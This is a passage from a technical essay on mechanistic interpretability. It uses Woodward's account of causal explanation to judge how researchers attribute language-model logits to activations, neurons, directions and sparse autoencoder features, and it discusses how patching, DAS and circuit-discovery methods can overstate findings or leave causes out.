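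The choice of output variable can change which activations seem to explain the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) gave GPT-2 XL pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They ran the model on the second prompt while restoring some activations from the first, five layers at a time, and recorded how far the output moved back towards "Paris". Activations at the last token of the landmark's name had 4.33 times as much total effect as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference.

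Measuring effects in probability can also hide a cause altogether. The self-attention in each layer consists of several heads, and one head in the smaller model GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. This head would have had to lower the correct name's probability by 0.027, but that probability averaged only 0.03 before they restored the head, so it could hardly fall that far. It fell by 0.022, and they missed the head. They did detect it when they measured the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

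The logit difference has a weakness of its own. Researchers usually rescale it so that 0 means no recovery from the altered prompt and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the altered one. An intervention that breaks the model might make the two logits equal. This raises the difference from −4 to 0, so the intervention scores 0.5 although it did nothing to favour "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

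The logit difference is still in common use. *CircuitKIT* (2026) introduces a software toolkit for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce a particular behaviour of a model, and its experiments use the logit difference by default. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a version for groups of tokens, which adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural verbs. If the vocabulary has more singular verbs than plural ones, adding 1 to every logit changes the result, even though every probability stays the same. Subtracting averages rather than sums would avoid this.

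Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, list two common ways of scoring a circuit, the logit difference and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The latter compares the whole set of probabilities P that the intact model produces with the set Q that it produces after the intervention:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

In the example with three tokens, the KL divergence is 0.002 for the change to (6, 4, 0) and zero for the change to (6, 4, 1). It suits someone who wants to explain all the probabilities, but it also counts changes that may be of no interest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits that have the same size and come from the same automated method. The worse circuit had the lower KL divergence in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. For most tasks, the worse circuit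 was the one that agreed less often with the intact model's answer. This may be because a circuit can closely match the probabilities of many unimportant tokens and still get the answer wrong.

The logit difference is easier to measure and to divide among components than a probability, but that doesn't make it the correct effect to explain. Someone who wants to know how often a model will write "Paris" has to explain a probability. It would be a mistake to present the causes of one effect as the causes of another.

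### A model with three activations

The candidate causes also range from coarse to fine. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys the parts of a language model that researchers treat as causes. These include whole lists of activations, single numbers within a list (called neurons), and weighted sums of neurons. A single weighted sum is a direction, and several together form a subspace.

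A small example allows an exact comparison. Let the final list contain three neurons, a, b and c, and let the model compute its logits as follows:

$$z_{\text{Paris}} = a + b, \qquad z_{\text{Rome}} = a + c, \qquad z_{\text{the}} = 0.$$

If a = 3, b = 2 and c = 0, the logits are 5, 3 and 0. Raising a by 1 gives 6, 4 and 0, as in the earlier table.

| Cause variable | When the effect is "Paris" minus "Rome" | When the effect is the probabilities |
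|---|---|---|
| Whole list (a, b, c) | Omits nothing, but separates lists that differ only in a | Omits nothing, but separates (3, 2, 0) from (4, 1, −1) |
| Neuron b | Omits c | Omits a and c |
| Direction b − c | Omits nothing and separates nothing needlessly | Omits how "Paris" and "Rome" compare with "the" |
| Subspace (a + b, a + c) | Omits nothing, but separates (5, 3) from (6, 4) | Omits nothing and separates nothing needlessly |

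Which variable is best depends on the effect being explained. Under the 2010 requirement, the direction is best for the logit difference and the subspace is best for the probabilities. (P*) does not count needless separation as a fault, so under it the whole list, the direction and the subspace rank equally for the logit difference. The neuron b does badly under either version. Like SCARLET, it has two faults. It does not distinguish c = 0 from c = 1, although c affects the logit difference, and it separates (b, c) = (2, 0) from (3, 1), which both give a difference of 2.

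Mueller and colleagues hold that good causal explanations account for the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes. One of their criteria is sparsity, which means using as little of the network as possible. This resembles the ban on redundancy that Woodward dropped. Another criterion, faithfulness to the original model, is closer to the part of his requirement that he kept.

### Whole lists of activations

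Everything the input contributes to the output has to pass through the whole list in a given layer. If a researcher replaces the lists at every token's position with those from another prompt, the model produces exactly the output it would for that prompt, so the experiment shows only that the output depends on the prompt.

The list is a complete explanation if one also states the function from the list to the logits. That function is the rest of the network, which researchers have. *Mechanistic?* (2024) holds that complete explanations of complex causal models would be "burdensome and counterproductive". Under (P*), this burden does not make them worse explanations.

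The list at the last position determines the logits by itself only after the last layer. In an early layer, it lacks whatever information later layers will take from the other positions. If the model has not yet moved information from "Colosseum" to the end of the prompt, replacing the list at the end cannot change which city the model names.

At that point the logits are weighted sums of the list, apart from a step that rescales it. If $w_{\text{Paris}}$ and $w_{\text{Rome}}$ are the weights for the two tokens and h is the rescaled list, then, leaving aside any constant,

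$$z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}} = (w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot h.$$

A single direction thus captures everything relevant to the logit difference, and in a model with lists of 768 numbers, changes in the other 767 dimensions don't affect it. But citing this direction only restates the effect, so an informative explanation has to find a variable in an earlier layer or connect the direction to something in the prompt.

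If the effect is the full set of probabilities, an explanation can leave out much less. A model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has tens of thousands of logit differences, and together these will usually depend on all 768 dimensions. So there may be no short explanation of everything the model might write next, even though there is a short explanation of why it writes "Paris" rather than "Rome".

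### Single neurons and larger groups

Neurons are easy to list and intervene on, but most are hard to interpret. A single neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and several neurons might together represent one concept. A neuron's value then changes for reasons unrelated to the effect, and an explanation that cites only that neuron omits others on which the effect depends.

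Grouping neurons can fix the omission, but a list of 768 neurons has about $10^{231}$ possible groups, too many to test. Testing neurons one at a time and adding up the results can mislead, because their joint effect can differ from the sum. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, the largest effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They measured these effects in probability, which exaggerates some changes and hides others, so part of the gap may come from the choice of measure. But across the measures and methods they tried, the joint effect was typically at least 20 per cent larger than the sum.

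Another of their experiments shows that a group can be adequate over one range of states and inadequate over a wider one. In the task about John and Mary, a few heads help the model avoid repeating the name "John". Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary" and then restored these heads' original outputs. The rescaled logit difference rose to 1.04, a full recovery. But when they instead added random noise to the model's representation of the second "John", restoring the same heads brought the difference back only to 0.49. They suspect that the noise disrupts later parts of the model by producing activations unlike any that arise from real text. The state (1,1) in the small network had a similar effect. For someone who cares only about real sentences, these heads may capture everything that matters about the change of name.

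### Directions and subspaces

Directions and subspaces can capture a concept that the network spreads over many neurons, as the rotation did in the earlier network that learned its own weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think the relevant variables are generally not neurons. They compare these variables to subatomic particles, which scientists had to posit before they could discover them.

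One direction may still be too few. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mention earlier work finding that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a cycle. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and we measure each day's position only along the line from the centre to Monday. Monday gets the value 1, while Tuesday and Sunday both get 0.62. If the effect is which day the model names as the next one, this direction omits a dependence, because Tuesday should lead to "Wednesday" and Sunday to "Monday". Tilting the line slightly would separate the seven days, but if activations can lie anywhere on the circle, every line gives some different activations the same value, and we need a two-dimensional subspace.

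Even a subspace can be the wrong kind of variable. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that some features lie in the magnitude of an activation vector rather than its direction. If an effect depends only on $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, no single weighted sum of a and b captures it. The pair (a, b) does, but it also distinguishes between points on the same circle around the origin, which all have the same effect.

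Researchers cannot try every direction, because there are infinitely many, so they have to train an extra model to find the weights. Mueller and colleagues warn that this model may learn concepts that the original model did not use. To find a subspace of several dimensions, researchers generally also need a specific hypothesis and pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest. Such a search can confirm a guess about which variable matters, but it is less likely to reveal a variable that nobody had thought of.

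### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a prior hypothesis. It is a separate network that turns a list of activations x into another list f, usually much longer, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up fixed directions $d_i$, each multiplied by one entry of f:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where b is a constant. Training makes two quantities small, the error in rebuilding x and a penalty for active entries:

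$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

S measures how much of f is active, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each entry of f is called a feature. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The paper also includes an introduction to the method.

Neither quantity is defined in terms of the logits. The grain of the features depends on the penalty, the number of features in the autoencoder, and how common and how similar the activations are. It may not match the grain needed to explain a particular effect.

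One frequent mismatch is *feature splitting*, in which a larger autoencoder has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Suppose the model's next logits depend only on whether the last token was punctuation. The three features together, with a function that treats them alike, omit nothing, as with COLOUR. But an explanation that cites only the comma feature is like one that cites SCARLET, because "no comma" covers both full stops and ordinary words, which have different effects on the logits.

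*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains it using India and Asia as an example. Since India is in Asia, an autoencoder can reduce its penalty by leaving the Asia feature off whenever the India feature is on. Suppose a model has to name the continent a country is in.

| Country in the prompt | Asia feature | India feature | Top token |
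|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | on | off | Asia |
| Thailand | on | off | Asia |
| India | off | on | Asia |
| France | off | off | Europe |

The Asia feature is off for both India and France, which lead to different answers, so an explanation that cites only this feature omits a dependence. Citing both features, with the rule that either one leads to "Asia", fixes this. But the researcher has to know that the Asia feature misses India. Someone who looked only at examples in which the feature was on would find Asian countries every time and could easily conclude that it represents them all.

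The standard test for absorption uses the first letters of words. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise from the activations which letter a word starts with. They then find the main features for each letter, as *AbsTopK* (2025) describes, and look for words that the probe classifies correctly although those features are off. If another feature is active and points in nearly the same direction as the probe, they count it as having absorbed the letter. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this test gives more consistent results across layers than an earlier version, which used ablation. However, the newer test measures what a feature contributes to the probe, so researchers need an intervention to establish whether absorption also affects a logit.

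Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a case in which the specific features disappear and only the general one remains. They calculate when the penalty makes this worthwhile. Suppose k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together, and each differs from their shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. Representing them separately costs λ for each, or kλ. Using only the shared direction costs λ but leaves an error, which we can take to be kα². The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

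$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings tested. An autoencoder above the threshold omits something important if the next token depends on which fruits the text mentions, but not if the token depends only on whether the text mentions fruit.

Needless separation also causes a problem here that it does not cause in Woodward's examples, because an autoencoder has a limited number of features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points around a circle could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" it with many features that each cover a small stretch. If the same happens with a real model, these features may take the place of features for rarer concepts, which would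 leave those concepts out of the explanation.

*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a penalty that is computed separately for each input, so nothing encourages an autoencoder to represent the same concept with the same feature on different inputs. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards this consistency, and reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.

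### Is there a best set of features?

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough autoencoder would find a model's "true" features, as researchers had once hoped. They asked whether the features are complete and whether they are atomic, meaning that they do not break down into simpler ones. For GPT-2 small, they used eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer.

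To test completeness, they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Adding features that overlapped with ones the smaller autoencoder already had mostly made its reconstructions worse, because it then represented the same information twice. Adding features whose directions were unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had missed some information altogether.

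To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained further autoencoders on the features' own directions. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They use coloured shapes to explain why an autoencoder learns such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, it needs only six features, but two must be active for every object. If it instead has nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active, which lowers the penalty on active features.

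The nine features fully specify which object is present, but they don't represent colour and shape separately. Colour and shape are distinct variables by Woodward's test, since any colour can go with any shape. A researcher who wants to know what would happen if a blue square were red has to work out which of the nine features should replace "blue square". With six features, she turns off "blue", turns on "red" and leaves "square" unchanged.

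Leask and colleagues conclude that the size of an autoencoder is a subjective choice, and advise researchers to try several sizes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise deny that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They would judge each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Woodward's requirement partly fits this view, because different effects call for different variables. But once a researcher has chosen which effect to explain, an autoencoder that merges states that influence it differently does worse than one that keeps them apart, and this is not subjective.

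The evidence of incompleteness is also indirect, because Leask and colleagues measured how well the autoencoders rebuild activations rather than their effect on logits. Missing information might not affect a given logit, and a small error might change it a lot. Suppose an activation is (10, 2) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (10, 0). The reconstruction accounts for 96 per cent of the activation's squared length, but if the logit difference equals the second number, the features account for none of that difference.

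The error term, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features contribute to one another and to a logit on a particular prompt. If the graph leaves out the error terms, it omits any influence they have on the logit. Including them as causes shows how much of the logit the features leave unexplained, but it doesn't explain that part, because an error term is a list of numbers with no interpretation.

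### What a complete explanation has to include

Suppose someone wants to explain why a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Under Woodward's requirement, she must first name the effect, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", and then cover the full range of the cause. A common experiment is to replace activations with those from "The Louvre is in". If the difference changes sign, she has shown that the activations satisfy (M*), but she has not covered the full range, because she has tested only two landmarks. Her variable is like Franklin-Hall's V, which had values only for scarlet and cyan, and she cannot tell from it what would happen with Big Ben.

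The choice of replacement prompt also determines which variable she is studying. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, whereas an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes only the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" shows which activations determine the kind of place the model names. These comparisons might all miss a component that makes the model name a place at all, because the model has to name a place in every prompt.

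She also has to state the function. Researchers often present results as a chart of how much each activation matters, but such a chart does not show which values lead to which logits. For the landmarks, the function would have to give the logit difference for each value of the variable, including values that favour neither city.

Finally, a researcher should keep variables separate if she can set them separately, because models often contain backups. In the task about John and Mary, some heads copy the correct name to the output, and if she disables one, another partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference and its backup adds nothing, disabling the head lowers the difference by only 0.6, and disabling both lowers it by 2. A variable for whether at least one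 of the two heads is working does not change when only the main head is disabled, so it cannot account for the loss of 0.6. An explanation that cites only the main head is also incomplete, because it omits what happens when the backup is disabled too.

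## Testing what an explanation of logits leaves out

An explanation that names an effect, a variable and a function can still have either of the faults Woodward lists: claiming a dependence that the model doesn't have, or omitting one that it does. Researchers usually test an explanation by replacing some activations and watching the output. This mainly detects the first fault, so they need a separate test for omissions.

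### Change the variable, then hold it fixed

Suppose a researcher claims that the difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" depends on which city a landmark is in. She says which activations carry this variable and what difference goes with each city. To look for falsity, she changes the variable:

1. She runs the model on a base prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and on a source prompt where the variable has another value, such as "The Louvre is in".
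2. She runs the base prompt again, replacing only the activations that carry the variable with those from the source.
3. She compares the resulting logit difference with the one her function predicts.
4. She repeats this for every value the explanation covers.

To look for omission, she holds the variable fixed and changes everything else:

1. She picks a source prompt of the same length that shares the base prompt's value, such as one about another Roman landmark.
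2. She runs the base prompt again, keeping the variable at its value and replacing the rest of that layer, at every token's position, with activations from the source.
3. She checks that the logit difference stays where it was.
4. She repeats this with many sources and for every value of the variable.

She must not replace the later layers, because they compute the logits from the variable, and replacing them would overwrite the result. The second test applies Woodward's main condition for conditional irrelevance to a network. If the coarse variable is held fixed, no change in the finer detail should change the effect.

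An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. In the earlier model with three activations, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" was D = b − c. Suppose b = 2 and c = 0, so D = 2.

| Explanation | Changing the variable | Holding it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of b adds 1 to D | Passes. Lowering b to 0 lowers D by 2. | Fails. With b at 2, raising c to 5 takes D to −3. |
| D is twice b − c | Fails. Lowering b − c from 2 to 1 lowers D by 1, not 2. | Passes. |
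| D equals b − c | Passes. | Passes. |

If the first explanation had predicted D itself instead of the change in D, the first test could also have exposed the omission, because prompts with the same b but different c would give different results. But averaging over prompts can hide these differences, and so can a score that records only which token had the highest logit.

The researcher can begin the second test without intervening, by running the model on several prompts about Roman landmarks and checking whether their logit differences agree. If one prompt gives 5 and another gives 2, the city alone doesn't account for the logit difference, although it may still account for the top token. She needs interventions to find out which part of the layer is responsible and to test combinations that no single prompt produces.

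### Which methods perform which test

Geiger and colleagues note that some researchers call interchange interventions "resampling ablations". Both names refer to the same operation, but tests that use it differ in which activations the researcher replaces and what she expects to happen.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions for the first test. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of cases in which the model's answer after the intervention matches a simpler causal model's prediction. Cases in which the source shares the base's value also test for omission, because the simpler model predicts no change. In the small network, for instance, replacing the state (1,0) with (0,1) tests whether MATCHED merges two states that have different effects.

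Distributed alignment search (DAS) also performs the first test, but it uses training to choose the subspace. Training adjusts the subspace until replacing the activations in it makes the model give the answer that the simpler causal model predicts. A good score is therefore partly a result of this search, so the researcher should measure it on inputs she did not use in training.

Researchers can run the second test by resampling. They replace whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs and expect the output to stay the same.

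### What follows from the last layer's arithmetic

Usually only experiments can establish that detail is irrelevant to a logit. The last layer is an exception, because the logits there are weighted sums of a rescaled list, h. In many models the rescaling is layer normalization, which subtracts the average m of the final list x and divides by a measure of spread, s:

$$h = \frac{x - m}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}.$$

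Here ε is a tiny constant, and the formula leaves out learned constants and absorbs learned multipliers into W, the matrix of output weights. Substituting for h in the earlier formula for a logit difference gives

$$z_{\text{Rome}} - z_{\text{Paris}} = \frac{(w_{\text{Rome}} - w_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot (x - m)}{s}.$$

The logit difference depends on x only through the numerator and s, so once these two numbers are fixed, nothing else in the final list affects it. No experiment is needed to establish this.

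Changing x can alter the logits through s even when W gives the changed entries zero weight. Suppose W gives zero weight to the last two of x's four entries, and x = (3, −3, 0, 0) gives "Paris", "Rome" and "the" logits of 5, 3 and 0. Adding (0, 0, 4, −4) to x multiplies s by 5/3, and so multiplies every logit by 3/5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 3, 0 | 3, 1.8, 0 |
| "Paris" minus "Rome" | 2 | 1.2 |
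| Probability of "Paris" | 0.876 | 0.740 |
| Top token | Paris | Paris |

A direction that the output matrix maps to zero can therefore change the logits, their differences and the probabilities without changing which token ranks first.

Real models have neurons that act this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. They ranked the 768 directions of GPT-2 Small's final list by how much the output matrix scales them and found that the scaling drops almost to zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the last dozen or so directions.

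To test whether these neurons work through normalization, they set one neuron at a time to its average value and measured how much the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization's scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for the six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, where they changed how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens but rarely changed the top token.

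*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a useful control by comparing GPT-2 Medium with a version that has no layer normalization. Ablating the top three such neurons lowered the entropy of the original model's predictions by over 3 per cent but changed its loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the version without normalization, the ablation changed neither entropy nor loss.

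Under Woodward's requirement, an explanation of the top token can usually omit these neurons, but an explanation of that token's probability must include them. Researchers who used direct logit attribution, which estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying its output by the output matrix, would wrongly conclude that the neurons are irrelevant to both. Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons affect the difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" only to the extent that one name is more common than the other.

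### When a part does more than the whole

Replacing the whole final list at the last position has the same effect, T, as replacing the whole prompt. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that replacing only one learned direction within the list often has an effect larger than T. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B read short film reviews, and the effect was measured by the change in the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great". Replacing the direction DAS had learned changed this difference by 3T on average. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2T to 4.8T. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of replacing the whole list.

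Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that DAS can get such a score without isolating the concept especially well. If we split a list into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of replacing the parts add up to the effect of replacing the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. So if replacing the whole list has effect T and replacing one part has effect 3T, replacing the rest must have an effect of about −2T. Holding the learned direction fixed and replacing everything else would then move the logit difference about twice as far as changing the prompt does, in the opposite direction, so the variable fails the second test badly.

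They give an example with two activations, whose sum is the effect. The input changes only the first, from 0 to 1. Replacing both activations raises the effect by 1, as does replacing the first alone. The single direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the direction in which the input moves the activations and the direction in which their sum grows fastest. Replacing only the component along it raises the effect by 1.207, because this also changes the second activation, which the input leaves unchanged. Replacing the rest then lowers the effect by 0.207.

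The possible excess depends on the angle θ between these two directions. When all prompts share the same pair of directions, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole list's effect, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

This is 1.5 at 60 degrees. For the film reviews the formula predicts a maximum of 3.14, which corresponds to about 79 degrees.

The training objective affects how much of the possible excess appears. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training favours a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match each pair's total effect, the result came close to T across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. An explanation should therefore predict how much the effect changes, and overshooting that prediction counts against the explanation.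 Matching T on average is still weak evidence for a particular direction, because many directions can do so.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare a learned direction with the whole list or lists at the same site, because T is not the right reference at every site. In Pythia-410m, for example, replacing whole lists at only two words of the review moved the effect by about 120 per cent of T in two layers, since the model then mixed activations from two prompts.

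An earlier paper described an extreme case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, consider a component with two special directions. The prompts differ along one of them, but nothing later in the model reads it, so it is disconnected. Later parts of the model would respond to the other, but the prompts don't differ along it, so it is dormant. DAS can combine the two:

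$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right).$$

If the prompts differ by 1 along the disconnected direction, replacing the activation's component along v moves the activation by 0.5 along the disconnected direction and 0.5 along the dormant one. The movement along the dormant direction changes the output, even though replacing the whole activation would not change it.

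Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2's processing of sentences like the one about John and Mary. It seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments supported its role. They connect the problem to fact editing, where researchers change a model's weights to make it give a different answer. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain why it succeeds even in layers that don't store the fact.

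Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they argued in part that a direction found by DAS still lets people predict and manipulate the model. Woodward's framework can accommodate both sides. Intervening on the direction changes the output, so it satisfies (M*) and can be used to steer the model. But the direction doesn't explain why the model answers differently on two ordinary prompts, because the part of it that affects the output doesn't differ between them. The intervention may also create an activation that no input produces, like the state (1,1) in the small network.

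### Mappings that fit any algorithm

DAS searches only for directions and subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens when the search can use any reversible transformation of the activations. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, that every algorithm for a task then matches the network perfectly rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
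- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The experiments go further than the theorem, because the matches also appear in networks that cannot do the task. One experiment uses the small network's task of deciding whether two pairs agree. With linear mappings, accuracy falls in the third layer, which suggests the information is harder to reach there, but this fall disappears with non-linear mappings. The most complex mapping reaches an IIA of over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

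They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm chooses between the names using one inner variable, which records the order in which they recur. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but non-linear mappings reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer mapping fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only once training had finished.

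A simple case makes this less surprising. At any layer, the logit difference is some function F of the activations. If F is well behaved, we can find new coordinates for the activations in which the first coordinate is F. Changing this coordinate changes the logit difference by exactly the predicted amount, and holding it fixed keeps the difference fixed whatever happens to the others. The coordinate passes both tests, but it is only the logit difference under another name. The mapping to the new coordinates performs the computation that the explanation was supposed to attribute to the model.

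Passing the two tests is therefore evidence only if the researcher limits the mapping beforehand. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to set the limit. They think linear mappings may be advisable when there is reason to believe that the model encodes the relevant features linearly. But they note that even linear mappings sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, so these too may learn the task. Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. The mapping's accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names, whereas a variable that summarises what the logits depend on should also work for names that were not used in the search.

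### Many explanations of one behaviour

Limiting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement their steps. It found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

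Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are much larger than any of these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how ambiguous they are.

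Some of this multiplicity is harmless under Woodward's requirement, which allows several variables to tie. Some also reflects a lenient test. A circuit counts as perfect if it gives the right answers after everything else is removed, even though the removed parts may still affect the output of the intact network. Holding the circuit fixed and varying the rest might expose omissions, especially if the effect being explained is the exact output rather than a yes-or-no answer. But stricter tests of circuits would not remove all the conflicts, because the 159 mappings passed interchange tests and still include different algorithms.

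Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend making such ambiguity explicit. They want each causal claim about a model to specify three things:

- *The estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in a logit difference.
- *The intervention class* is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers.
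- *The equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

The first two largely correspond to what Woodward's requirement already needs, a fixed effect and a range of possibilities. The third adds to the requirement, because a researcher can find that one variable omits less than the variables it was compared with without having ruled out other variables that would do equally well.

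Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared the wording of each claim with what its method can establish, and judged that readers could take about half the claims to be stronger than the evidence supports. For example, a paper might report a patching result as the discovery of "the" circuit. The count depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

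### Causes that hide one another

Both tests can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same effect without it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research systematically overlooks such cases because it looks for components whose removal changes the output. When several components are each sufficient for an effect, which philosophers call overdetermination, removing any one of them leaves the effect unchanged.

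Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to raise the logit of "Rome" 4 above that of "Paris".

| Head 1 | Head 2 | "Rome" minus "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4 |
| off | on | 4 |
| on | off | 4 |
| off | off | 0 |

On a prompt about the Colosseum, both heads are on. A researcher who disables them one at a time sees no change and may conclude that neither matters. If she explains the difference by head 1 alone, switching off head 2 while head 1 stays on also changes nothing, so her explanation seems complete. She can detect the omission only by holding head 1 off and varying head 2.

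Sources that share head 1's value may not help her. If both heads are on for every prompt about Rome and off for every prompt about Paris, any source with head 1 off will have head 2 off too. She then has to set the heads separately, which Woodward's criterion for distinct variables allows. The omission might not matter to someone interested only in ordinary prompts, but it will mislead anyone who wants to know what happens when a head fails.

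Joshi and colleagues (2026), who include Mueller, return to the problem. They point out that patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that it is necessary or the only one that can do so. They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test in both directions. Turning on either head when both are off raises the difference from 0 to 4, while turning off either when both are on leaves it at 4. This mismatch suggests that one head can back up the other. Whether head 1 was necessary on a particular prompt depends on what happens to head 2. It was necessary if head 2 stays off, but not if head 2 is free to operate. Researchers can rerun the same prompt under either condition, which doctors cannot do with a patient, so the main difficulty is specifying which condition the claim is about.

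Mueller raises another problem for explanations with several steps. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His ducking depended on the boulder and his survival depended on his ducking, but his survival didn't depend on the boulder, since he would also have lived if it had never moved. Likewise, each step in an explanation that traces a chain of activations can be correct even though the first activation has no effect on the logit.

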